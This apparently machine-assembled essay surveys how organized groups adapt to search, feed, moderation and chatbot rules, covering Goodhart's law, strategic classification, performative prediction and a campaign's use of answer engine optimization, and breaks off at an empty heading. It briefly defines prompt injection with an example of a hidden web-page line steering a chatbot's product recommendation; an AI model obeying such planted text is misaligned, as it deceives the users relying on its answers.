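# How organized groups adapt to changes in AI ranking and moderation

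## What strategic adaptation is and how it differs from ordinary optimization

Strategic adaptation means changing one's behavior in response to a system's rule in order to get a better result from that system. People did this long before computers. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, mention drivers who take back roads on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints, whether or not they have been drinking. On the internet, the most important rules are those of search engines, social media feeds, moderation software and AI chatbots. Together these systems determine much of what people read and watch, so organized groups have good reason to study their rules. An organized group is any set of people or accounts acting on a shared plan, such as a company, a party, an online community, a state propaganda operation, or a single operator with many accounts.

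Some kinds of adaptation have names. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing web pages, or the links to them, so that the pages rank higher in search results. Brigading is coordinated voting, rating, commenting or reporting by a group that wants to change how a site treats a piece of content. Moderation evasion means altering a post so that the software enforcing a site's rules fails to catch it. Prompt injection, which is newer, means placing text where an AI model will read it and treat it as an instruction. For example, someone might hide a line in a web page to get a chatbot to recommend a product.

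In ordinary optimization, an engineer adjusts a system to do better on a fixed target, and no opponent responds to the changes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumptions behind this practice: the data come from a world that does not react to the system, and the world after launch resembles the world before it. A benchmark stays the same when a system improves, but people change their behavior in response. The harder a system exploits a pattern in past behavior, the faster other actors change that behavior, and the pattern disappears. The paper calls this effect self-undermining. It argues from theory and examples and does not measure how fast the effect happens.

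### How signals become decisions

A search engine starts from signals, which are measurable facts about a page. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the most basic signal is whether the page contains the words of the query. Google also considers whether prominent websites link to the page, and aggregated data on how people interact with results. The weight of each signal depends on the query, so freshness matters more in a search for news than in a search for a definition. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality the designer wants, such as relevance or trustworthiness. Google acknowledges that matching words can be a poor proxy, since a person who searches for "dogs" probably does not want a page that repeats the word hundreds of times.

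Social feeds work from predictions about the viewer. Engineers at Meta, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the core formula for Instagram's feed, leaving aside a few terms that the live system multiplies together:

s(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(c)

Here c is a candidate post, each pⱼ is a prediction of something the viewer might do with it (like it, comment, save it, share it, or spend a certain number of seconds on it), and each wⱼ is the weight Meta gives that action. Late in the process, the system scores a few hundred candidates each time someone opens the feed. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. Post A, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, scores 0.30. Post B, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, scores 0.45. B ranks first, though far fewer people would like it. Anyone who works out that comments carry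 so much weight has a reason to write posts that provoke them.

A system's objective is the quantity its designers build it to maximize or enforce. In a feed, several proxies lie between that objective and anything a viewer would call a good post. In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) borrow a three-layer scheme from the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg. The bottom layer is the input data, such as recorded taps and profile details. The middle layer is a predicted outcome, such as the chance of a like. The top layer is the outcome itself, which is a proxy for what the designer cares about but cannot observe. Users can tamper most easily with the input data, because they supply it.

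The upper layers are unreliable even when nobody tampers with them. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's like prediction and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants reordered their feeds by values they chose, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement order. A language model judged which values each post expressed, so the study compares one proxy with another, but a complete lack of correlation is still hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement tracks what users value.

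A moderation classifier is a model that decides whether content breaks a rule and should be removed, hidden or demoted. It typically estimates the probability that a post breaks the rule, and the platform acts when the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. The rule may forbid drug sales, but the model can only use words, images and account history to detect them. Duffy and Meisner's *Platform governance at the margins* describes how software connected with TikTok's Creator Marketplace blocked queries for the word "Black", including references to Black Lives Matter. The word was a bad proxy for whatever TikTok wanted to catch.

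Any platform that ranks has to use proxies, which better engineering can improve but not eliminate. Bambauer and Zarsky write that any scheme that treats people differently according to merit, need or risk has to estimate a "key characteristic" that nobody can observe directly. The only alternative is to treat everyone alike, as a lottery or a queue does.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

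*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest scores also selects for luck and error. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the designer's own intervention breaks that link, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. The adversarial variant requires another actor with different goals, whose behavior breaks the link.

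Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of the adversarial variant. In one, an outsider exploits a selection that the designer was going to make anyway. Suppose a platform wants to promote quality, G, but can measure only a score, M = G + X, where X is error that changes the score without changing quality. A group wants something else, A, such as exposure for its candidate, and favors posts for which A × X is large. If X is random noise around zero, this product is uncorrelated with A across all posts. But the platform shows people only high-scoring posts, which mostly have a positive X, and among those a large product goes with a large A. The group therefore benefits from the platform's filter without having to alter it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case to Campbell's law, which holds that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there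 will be to corrupt it.

In the other form, the designer creates the motive. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Publishers who live on traffic from a feed are in roughly the same position as the breeders, since the operator rewards a high score and they produce one. A state operation with a political aim looks more like the outsider with its own purposes. Many real groups are a mixture, such as a party that wants both votes and advertising money.

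The resulting damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes the same equation, in which the score equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. This matters for rankings because people see mostly the top-scoring items. If an organized group can greatly inflate a few scores, it produces these extreme errors, and a small number of accounts could do disproportionate harm.

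The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the scheme's adversarial category as extremely broad compared with the others. That seems right, because it includes spammers, propagandists and job applicants who polish their résumés, and it does not separate people who fool a measure from people who respond to it by getting better.

### A definition of gaming

Gaming is the part of strategic adaptation that fools the measure. A group games a system when all of the following hold:

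1. The group knows the rule or has inferred it.
2. It changes its behavior because of the rule.
3. Its score rises without a matching rise in what the score should measure.

For a moderation classifier, a rising score means a better result for the group, so in practice a lower estimated chance of a violation.

In an example from Bambauer and Zarsky, an algorithm estimates people's health from their food purchases and their Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. Someone who starts exercising and eating well raises the estimate by becoming healthier, which is improvement. Buying carrots without eating them and strapping the Fitbit to the dog is gaming, because it raises the estimate without improving the person's health. Gaming must be intentional, but it can bring some real benefit. If walking to the shop for the carrots does the buyer slight good, it is still gaming because the estimate rises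 far more than their health improves. Bambauer and Zarsky use the term without blame and think that the motives of people who game range from parasitic to noble.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the same distinction into mathematics. Write Y for a person's true quality and f for the decision rule. The improvement that the rule produces is

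I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y],

the average true quality after adaptation minus the average before. If the result is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, in their terms, it encourages gaming. By that definition a rule that everybody ignores would count as encouraging gaming, since the difference is zero, which is a reason to keep knowledge and motive in the definition as well.

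Their running example is a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired have improved. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise only the applicants' scores. The company may see the same correlation in its records either way. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is as hard as discovering the causes behind the correlation. Methods for separating improvement from a mere rise in score usually assume that somebody already knows which features are causal, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) observes that this knowledge is often unavailable. The hardest part of the definition to establish in a real case is therefore often whether a score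 rose without a matching gain.

Several other things can look like gaming by a group:

- **Ordinary drift** is change that would have happened under a different rule too. Searches and links surge during an election because people are interested in the election. Some drift even comes from the system itself without being strategic: Trivedi and colleagues cite pilots whose flying skills decay because they rely on autopilot, and no pilot forgets how to fly in order to influence an autopilot.
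- **Uncoordinated gaming** meets all three conditions, but each person acts alone. High school students who cram for the SAT, the American college admissions test, are a familiar case. Ten thousand of them can spoil a measure without any plan, though they cannot divide up tasks or time their actions together.
- **Software intrusion** changes the machinery. A group that games a ranking feeds it inputs of a kind that it accepts from everyone; an intruder breaks in and alters the code, the stored data or other people's accounts. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise lists the spoofing of inputs separately from direct hacking. Prompt injection sits awkwardly on the border, because the text arrives by the normal route and then takes over part of the program's job.

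### Hard cases

Chatbots gave voters only basic facts about Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, and left out his focus on helping small businesses. When a user asked one chatbot whom to support in the primary, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and cited her focus on small businesses, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from July. Lloyd then published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website. Afterward, the chatbots connected his personal history with his policy goals, and the answer about the primary shifted in his favor.

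He had help from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something launched in June 2026. The tool asks chatbots questions in real browser sessions and advises candidates on what to change. Lloyd said in a report carried by Stocktonia that CampSight had suggested better wording for his policy pages, explained which keywords would stand out, and proposed code to help chatbots pick up the site. This practice of changing online text so that AI-generated answers mention or cite it is called answer engine optimization or generative engine optimization (GEO).

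Lloyd changed his website because he had inferred the rule. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the chatbot is supposed to do. The new page made its description of the candidates more accurate by supplying true information that had been missing. But if the chatbot is supposed to say who deserves a vote, the change was gaming, because it raised Lloyd's standing without changing his merits. The evidence for the swing is thin, since it comes from one candidate's before-and-after with no comparison. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots would not endorse a candidate at all, so what Lloyd saw may have depended on the chatbot or on the wording of the question. The same study does support the weaker claim that a candidate's website can affect chatbots' answers. In Georgia's Senate race, Jon Ossoff's clear and well-annotated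 issues pages gave him an edge in citations.

Health educators who respell words so that a classifier will not wrongly remove their posts also know the rule and change their behavior because of it. The respelling lowers the classifier's estimate of the chance that they broke the rule. This is not gaming, because they had not broken the rule and the lower estimate is more accurate. A seller of banned drugs who uses the same respelling is gaming, but a classifier that reads only the text may be unable to tell the two apart.

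Workers who coordinate the data they give to an employer's algorithm may be bargaining or gaming, depending on whether they mean to mislead it. Suppose the algorithm estimates the lowest pay that drivers will accept, and the drivers agree to refuse every job below a certain price. If they mean it, they are bargaining, because their refusals accurately show what the group will accept. They are gaming if they refuse for a week to mislead the estimate and intend to take the old rate later, though calling this gaming doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a related tactic, obfuscation, in which people flood a system with misleading data as a form of protest. In 2016, for example, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, after rumors that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. Van den Boom's *The right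 to game AI-systems* goes further and proposes a legal right to game systems in areas such as insurance and welfare.

A platform's permission does not determine whether a change is strategic adaptation or ordinary optimization. Within a search engine's guidelines, a website owner can make pages load faster on phones, which helps readers as well as the ranking. The owner can also rewrite headings to match popular queries without making the articles more useful, which improves only the ranking. Sax and Wang describe companies that sell help with their own scoring systems. Consumers can pay to learn how the FICO credit score responds to different data, and the dating app Tinder announced, but later dropped, a coaching service that promised better matches.

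### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Platforms rarely write their rules in terms of gaming. The best-known alternative is Meta's category of coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta's policy page *Inauthentic Behavior* uses the wider term, inauthentic behavior, for networks of accounts under common control that deceive Meta or its users or evade enforcement. It defines the coordinated kind as particularly sophisticated inauthentic behavior "where false identities are central to the operation" and where the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or appear authentic. The standards apply "agnostic of content or ideology," and the company had already said in Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it acts on behavior, not on who the actors are.

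Meta's definition has changed. *Security threats* (2022) still described coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate, with fake accounts at their center. The current definition refers to false identities, and the policy's change log shows that Meta removed a requirement that operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate.

Deceiving people about identity and gaming a ranking overlap, but they are different. Five hundred fake accounts that like each other's posts do both. Five hundred real supporters who like a candidate's posts on a schedule deceive nobody about who they are, yet they may lift the posts well beyond the interest that other people have in them. A fake persona that talks strangers into something by private message deceives them but need not involve a ranking. Meta's test is practical because investigators can often establish that an account is fake, whereas nobody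 knows a post's "true" popularity. But the test misses a lot of coordination by real people. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice." Gleicher (2020), writing as Facebook's head of security policy in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct.

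### Who decides what the score should measure

Calling something gaming presupposes that the system has a proper goal, and people may not agree on one. *Algorithmically recognizable* (Gillespie, 2017) makes this objection strongly. In 2003 the columnist Dan Savage, angry at Senator Rick Santorum's remarks about homosexuality, had his readers choose an obscene new meaning for the senator's surname, then put it on a website. Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to it. For most of a decade the site was Google's top result for the name, above the senator's own pages, until it dropped in 2012. Those links could be seen as a trick or as a fair record of what many people thought of the senator. Gillespie argues that nearly everyone who publishes on the web wants attention and coordinates a little to get it, and that the line between genuine signals and gaming is "arbitrary but conventional."

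Platforms also draw that line in their own favor. Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* reports work by Caitlin Petre and colleagues, who coined the phrase "platform paternalism" for companies that pose as neutral while making rules that suit their business. Miller and colleagues similarly concede that in their own field, "good" and "bad" adaptation usually mean good and bad for the system's operator.

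The objection succeeds against anyone who treats "gaming" as a plain fact about conduct, but it is weaker against a claim that says which goal was gamed. If Google's results should give a searcher the page that most people typing "Santorum" are looking for, Savage's campaign probably gamed them. If they should reflect what the linking public thinks of the senator, it mostly did not, though an organized readership is hardly a fair sample of the public. Claims about feeds also need to name the goal. Chen and colleagues count sessions and daily active users as the core measures of success for Meta's ranking changes. If a group's posts bring people back to the app every day, but few of those people would say they value the group, it has served the operator's goal and gamed the viewers' goal.

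Whether a group had worked out a rule, and whether it changed its behavior because of that rule, are questions of fact. Investigators can look at dates, internal messages and what the group did when the rule changed again. People can agree on the answers even if they disagree entirely about what a feed is for.

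## Predicting how people respond to a published decision rule

A designer who can predict how people will respond to a decision rule can allow for their response before publishing the rule. The main theory for doing so is strategic classification, which treats the designer and the people subject to the rule as players in a game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so the number of books ought to help an admissions office choose. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the office counts them can buy books that nobody reads.

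### Strategic classification

The designer moves first and commits to a classifier f, a rule that accepts a person (f = 1) or rejects them (f = −1) on the basis of their features x, the facts about them that the classifier can measure. Each person sees the rule and may then change their features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Their best response, meaning the action that serves them best given the rule, is

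Δ(x) = argmax_y [ f(y) − c(x, y) ],

the features that leave them best off after they have paid for the change. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person changes features only if some accepted combination costs less than 2 to reach. Someone who already passes does nothing. The designer anticipates all this and picks the f that maximizes

Pr[ f(Δ(x)) = h(x) ],

the share of people whom the rule sorts correctly after they have responded. Here h(x) is the correct decision for a person's original features. Changing the features never changes h, so all adaptation in this model is gaming.

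How hard the designer's problem is depends on the costs of changing features. In the easiest case, each set of features has a fixed cost however a person acquires it, as with books. Moving from x to y then costs the difference, or nothing if y costs less. Hardt and colleagues prove that an optimal rule is to accept everyone whose features cost more than a certain amount, and that an efficient algorithm can learn this amount from examples. The rule ranks people by how much their features would cost to fake, and uses the examples only to set the cutoff.

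When costs can take any form, the problem is NP-hard even to approximate closely. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always come within 1/N^η of the best achievable accuracy, where N is the number of people and η is any fixed positive number. This holds even if the designer knows the correct decision for everybody. In the proof, every move costs either 1.5, which is low enough that people will move to gain acceptance, or 2.5, which is too high. Accepting features that good applicants can reach also lets in particular bad applicants who can reach them. Choosing which features to accept then becomes as hard as 3SAT, a logic puzzle for which nobody knows an efficient method. The theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within one percentage point of the best accuracy.

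Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The test assumed that changing a message hurts a spammer mostly by making the message less useful to them. A spammer loses almost nothing by lengthening a message, but earns less from one without its link or phone number. The resulting classifier beat a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and with errors in the assumed losses. However, the researchers set those losses by hand and simulated the gaming, so the test doesn't show that real spammers respond this way.

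### A cutoff example

Suppose people score whole numbers from 0 to 100, with equally many people at each score, and those at 60 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 10 to everyone, each faked point costs 1, and people who would just break even go ahead and fake. (Hardt and colleagues assume that such people stay put, which would shift the results by one point.)

Suppose people who really score 60 or more are qualified, and everyone is willing to fake up to 10 points to pass. A cutoff of 60 lets in everyone from 50 up, including the unqualified people at 50 to 59. A designer who expects this sets the cutoff at 70. Then only people who really score 60 or more will pass, so the rule makes no mistakes. But the qualified people at 60 to 69 have to fake points too, and for someone at 60, faking 10 points cancels out the entire benefit of passing.

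If faking gets easier, the cutoff has to rise. At 0.5 a point, people can fake up to 20 points, so the cutoff must be 80. At 0.1 a point, they can fake up to 100 points, so the cutoff would have to be 160, but the scale ends at 100. Even someone who scores 0 can then reach any cutoff, so no cutoff separates qualified people from unqualified ones.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the price that qualified people pay the social burden. They define it as

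B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | qualified ],

the average, over qualified people, of the least that each would have to spend in order to pass. The definition counts this amount whether or not the person decides to spend it. In the example it comes out as follows.

| Cost per faked point | Cutoff | Who passes | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 and up | 0 |
| 1 | 65 | 55 and up | 0.37 |
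| 1 | 70 | 60 and up | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 and up | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | 100 | everyone | 2.00 |

When each extra point costs 0.1, a cutoff of 100 leaves qualified people paying 2 each on average and keeps nobody out. The first three rows show a trade-off between accuracy and social burden. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that sorts people more accurately than the one a designer would use if nobody gamed also has a higher social burden. They argue that earlier researchers looked only at the two ends of this range, and that a designer will often do better with a cutoff in between, such as 65.

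The burden also falls unevenly when people's costs differ. Suppose half the people belong to a group with better tools, so raising their score costs them 0.5 a point, compared with 1 for everyone else. A cutoff of 70 admits group members who start at 50 or higher. A cutoff of 80 excludes the unqualified group members, but it also rejects qualified people outside the group who start at 60 to 69. No single cutoff sorts both halves correctly. At 80, the social burden is 2.56 for the group and 5.12 for everyone else. Milli and colleagues give the example of a platform that looks for "influencers" by counting followers, which rich people can buy instead of attracting.

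The researchers also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the lending cutoff to guard against gaming therefore widened the gap between the two groups in the burden of qualifying for a loan. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it would be to raise a score.

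### When the data depend on the model

Strategic classification derives each response from a person's costs and rewards. Performative prediction leaves these out and describes only how the data change when the model does. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that appear once a designer deploys a model with settings θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for that model's error on a data point z. A model is optimal if it has the lowest average error on the data that it brings about itself:

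θ_opt = argmin_θ E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that appear while it is in use:

θ_st = argmin_θ E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_st).

Many designers deploy a model, collect new data, retrain it and repeat, without trying to predict how people will respond. If this process converges, the resulting model is stable but not necessarily optimal.

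In the cutoff example, suppose that faking costs 1 per point and that the designer starts with a cutoff of 60 and later finds out who was qualified. Everyone whose true score is between 50 and 60 now shows up at 60. Ten of those eleven scores belong to unqualified people, so the designer raises the cutoff to 61. People from 51 to 61 then cluster at 61, and the cutoff rises again. It stops at 65, where the cluster contains five unqualified scores and six qualified ones, because rejecting the whole cluster would do more harm than good. Unqualified people at 55 to 59 keep getting in. A cutoff of 70 would stop them, but the designer can't learn from data collected at 65 how people would respond to 70. However, qualified people have to inflate their scores much less at 65. Milli and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the equilibrium cutoffs form a range with the optimal one at the top,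 and they count the lighter burden on qualified people as a reason to prefer the lower cutoffs.

Perdomo and colleagues show when retraining settles. Their condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model. This movement is measured by earth mover's distance, the least shifting needed to turn one set of data into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and a higher γ means the best model moves less when the data change. β limits how sharply the slope of the error function changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero, and retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge.

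The paper's example of stable and optimal models is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to a video platform. Suppose viewers would finish 70% of the videos of one kind and 30% of the other if the platform treated them alike. The platform places videos with high predictions more prominently. Every 10 points by which a prediction exceeds 50% raises the true rate by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2. The platform starts by predicting 50% for everything and observes 70% for the first kind. It then predicts 70% and observes 74%, and next predicts 74% and observes 74.8%. Each round reduces the remaining error to a fifth, so the predictions approach 75%, where the predicted and observed rates are equal.

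The optimal model predicts 83.3% for the same videos, but viewers then finish only 76.7% of them. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because exaggerated predictions make viewers' behavior more one-sided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means having the lowest average squared error, which may not be anyone's main goal for a video platform.

For a while the theory covered only models with a weak influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong. In one of his examples, the average time people spend watching a video is s + βf, where s is the part due to the video's quality, f is the platform's prediction and β (a different quantity from Perdomo and colleagues' β) is the strength of the prediction's influence. With s = 1 and β = 1.5, plain retraining from zero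 gives predictions of 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit. Adding a penalty δ on large predictions changes each update to

f_new = (s + βf) / (1 + δ),

which settles whenever the size of β is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1 it settles at 2. That overstates the video's quality, but it overstates every video's quality by the same factor, so the ranking comes out right.

The ranking is correct only if β is the same for every video. Hardt also shows that when β varies, each video ends at s/(1 + δ − β), with its own s and β. If two videos of equal quality have s = 1 and δ = 1, but β is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, they end at 0.67 and 2. A group whose members watch whatever the platform promotes from their own side would raise β for their videos. Fake viewing that continued at a steady rate, whatever the platform predicted, would become part of s. The theory calls s a stable signal because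 it does not depend on the model, so the term does not imply that the viewing is genuine.

### Known costs and full information

These theories assume that the designer knows how hard it is for people to respond, that people know the rule, that they calculate perfectly, that each acts alone, and that their responses change smoothly as the rule changes. An organized group that pools its knowledge is usually better informed and better at calculating than its members would be alone, so it fits the second and third assumptions better than most individuals do. But it breaks the other three.

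Designers rarely know how hard it is for people to fake the features a classifier uses, so *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) has the designer learn from people's responses. In each round, the designer announces a classifier, one person responds, and the designer sees only the features that person presents and, afterward, the correct label. The designer never sees the person's true features or how hard they are to change, which may differ from person to person. For a family of functions in which difficulty rises faster than in proportion to the size of the change, the paper's algorithm has an average error that approaches that of the best fixed classifier, measured by how people would have responded to that classifier. The paper also assumes that only people who deserve rejection, such as spammers, try to manipulate the result. This assumption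 excludes rules that work only if honest senders also disguise their mail.

The proof holds only if each person responds to the current classifier and then leaves. A group that comes back every day can instead accept a worse result today to skew what the classifier learns, as the drivers did in the earlier pay example. Dong and colleagues allow for the worst possible sequence of people, but they assume that nobody in it plans around what the designer will learn.

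Experiments can also measure how hard it is to manipulate the behavior a rule relies on. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field test in Kenya, with an app modeled on digital lending, that used randomized trials to estimate this difficulty for various kinds of phone use. Decision rules that took the estimates into account performed substantially better than standard machine learning. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people responded to real rewards. But the estimates can go out of date quickly if a group finds an easier method of manipulation and shares it.

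Knowledge of the rule also spreads over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that a designer could raise a cutoff gradually, since people learn gradually. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds these delays to the theory by letting the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. The framework covers groups that gain information and resources at different rates, and the paper proves that retraining still converges under certain conditions. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would work even when public, partly because outsiders can often infer a secret rule from its decisions. Groups that share their results have more decisions to infer it from.

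### Perfect rationality

If people responded perfectly to the hard cutoff of 70 in the earlier example, nobody would score from 60 to 69 and many would score exactly 70. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such patterns in earlier studies. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans, although lenders may also have used other cutoffs and other information. Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star.

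New York's high school exit exams did show jumps in the number of scores just above the cutoffs, because the teachers who marked the exams nudged students' scores over them. A 2012 grading reform largely took away the teachers' chance to do this, and the jumps disappeared. The teachers knew the rule exactly and controlled the score directly, whereas students could influence it only by studying. An organized group that knows a platform's threshold and controls many accounts is in some ways more like the teachers.

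Many people fail to respond well to a rule even when it is fully explained to them. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 Americans the exact weights that an AI system gave to parts of a college application. Participants then advised an imaginary relative on how to divide 10 hours of preparation. A best answer was found by 21 of 27 people when two parts had similar weights, 5 of 24 when two parts had unequal weights, and 1 of 24 when four parts had unequal weights. Most people gave too little time to the part with the most weight. People with more at stake might do better, since these participants earned an hourly rate and the applicant wasn't real.

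Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a firm can lose more when applicants respond badly to its decision rule than when they respond perfectly. This happens when many qualified applicants misjudge the rule and fall short of the cutoff.

A 2026 model tries to predict such mistakes. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, replace the rational player with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. In their model people feel losses more strongly than gains, by a factor of 2.25 in the main tests. They compare results with a rough personal reference point, and they treat a probability p as if it were

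w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With the default γ of 0.7, a 5% chance of acceptance feels like about 11%, and an 80% chance like about 68%. Designers who ignore this can err in two ways. They can over-defend, guarding against faking that never happens. In the cutoff example, if the qualified people at 60 to 69 do not fake, a cutoff of 70 rejects them all. Designers can also under-defend, so that when people fake more than a rational person would, the rule lets too many of them through.

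Lv and colleagues tested classifiers on six data sets with simulated responses. When the simulated people had psychological biases, training for biased responses raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points over training for rational ones. On data about adults' incomes, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 81.5%. When the simulated people were rational, training for biased responses did slightly better on three data sets and worse on the other three, losing about 3 points on the income data. The simulation generated biased responses using the same kind of psychology that the method assumes, so the large gains show mainly that it helps to have the right model of people. The rational model may still be the better guess for a group with analysts and a budget.

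### Smooth responses

As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, performative prediction replaces assumptions about what people want with an assumption of smoothness. Its convergence result requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case that violates this condition. The outcome is 0 whenever the model's prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

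Jagadeesan and colleagues show that cutoffs can cause similar problems under milder conditions. In a simple setting with one feature, stable cutoffs exist if nobody games or if everybody games perfectly. If some people game and the rest never do, no stable cutoff exists, however small either share is. Suppose one person in ten in the cutoff example never fakes. The designer's cutoff climbs from 60 to 65 as before. At 65, the only people left with scores of 60 to 64 are honest and qualified, because everyone willing to fake has moved up to 65. Lowering the cutoff to 60 therefore appears to let in only qualified people. But as soon as the designer lowers it, unqualified people from 50 up fake their way in, and the designer starts raising the cutoff again.

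They propose a more realistic model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors independent of other people's. These errors spread out the people who would otherwise cluster at the cutoff, so stable cutoffs exist again, even when some people never fake. The best cutoff is also lower than it would be if everyone gamed the rule perfectly, so qualified people bear less of a burden.

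Coordination can undo this remedy, because people who follow one organizer's reading of the rule all make the same error and move together, whereas separate errors would spread them out. For example, a group might cast 30% of the votes on a site and switch them all from one post to another when a weight in the ranking formula passes 0.5. If the switch moves each vote by a distance of 1, then changing the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the data by 0.3, and ε is at least 0.3/0.02 = 15. Retraining is sure to settle only if ε is below γ/β, which is never more than 1.

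### Independent actors

Strategic classification assumes that each person spends their own effort and collects their own reward. Members of a group can also spend effort for one another. A hundred accounts may promote a post that belongs to one of them, even though this is not an individual best response for the other ninety-nine. A designer who estimates how much effort a single account would spend promoting its own post will underestimate what the group will do.

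Existing extensions deal with only part of this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes results for several designers who retrain their models at the same time, and for populations in which people influence their neighbors. Because only one website can come first in a search result, each publisher's best response also depends on what the others do.

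Interdependence also affects how much a designer can learn from data. Perdomo and colleagues extend their convergence result from whole populations to samples, but the extension assumes independent draws. Votes from ten thousand strangers meet that assumption reasonably well. If one operator casts all ten thousand, the designer has in effect observed a single decision, and a formula that treats the votes as independent will give far too much confidence in the result.

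## What coordination adds to individual gaming

A thousand people who each find their own best response to a ranking rule will mostly work against one another, because they promote different posts, know different things about the rule and act at different times. A coordinated group of the same size can pool what its members learn, supply enough matching data to change what a model learns, appear to be a thousand people who agree independently, and move everyone to a new plan at once. But it also has to recruit and instruct its members and keep the platform from noticing them.

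### Pooled discovery

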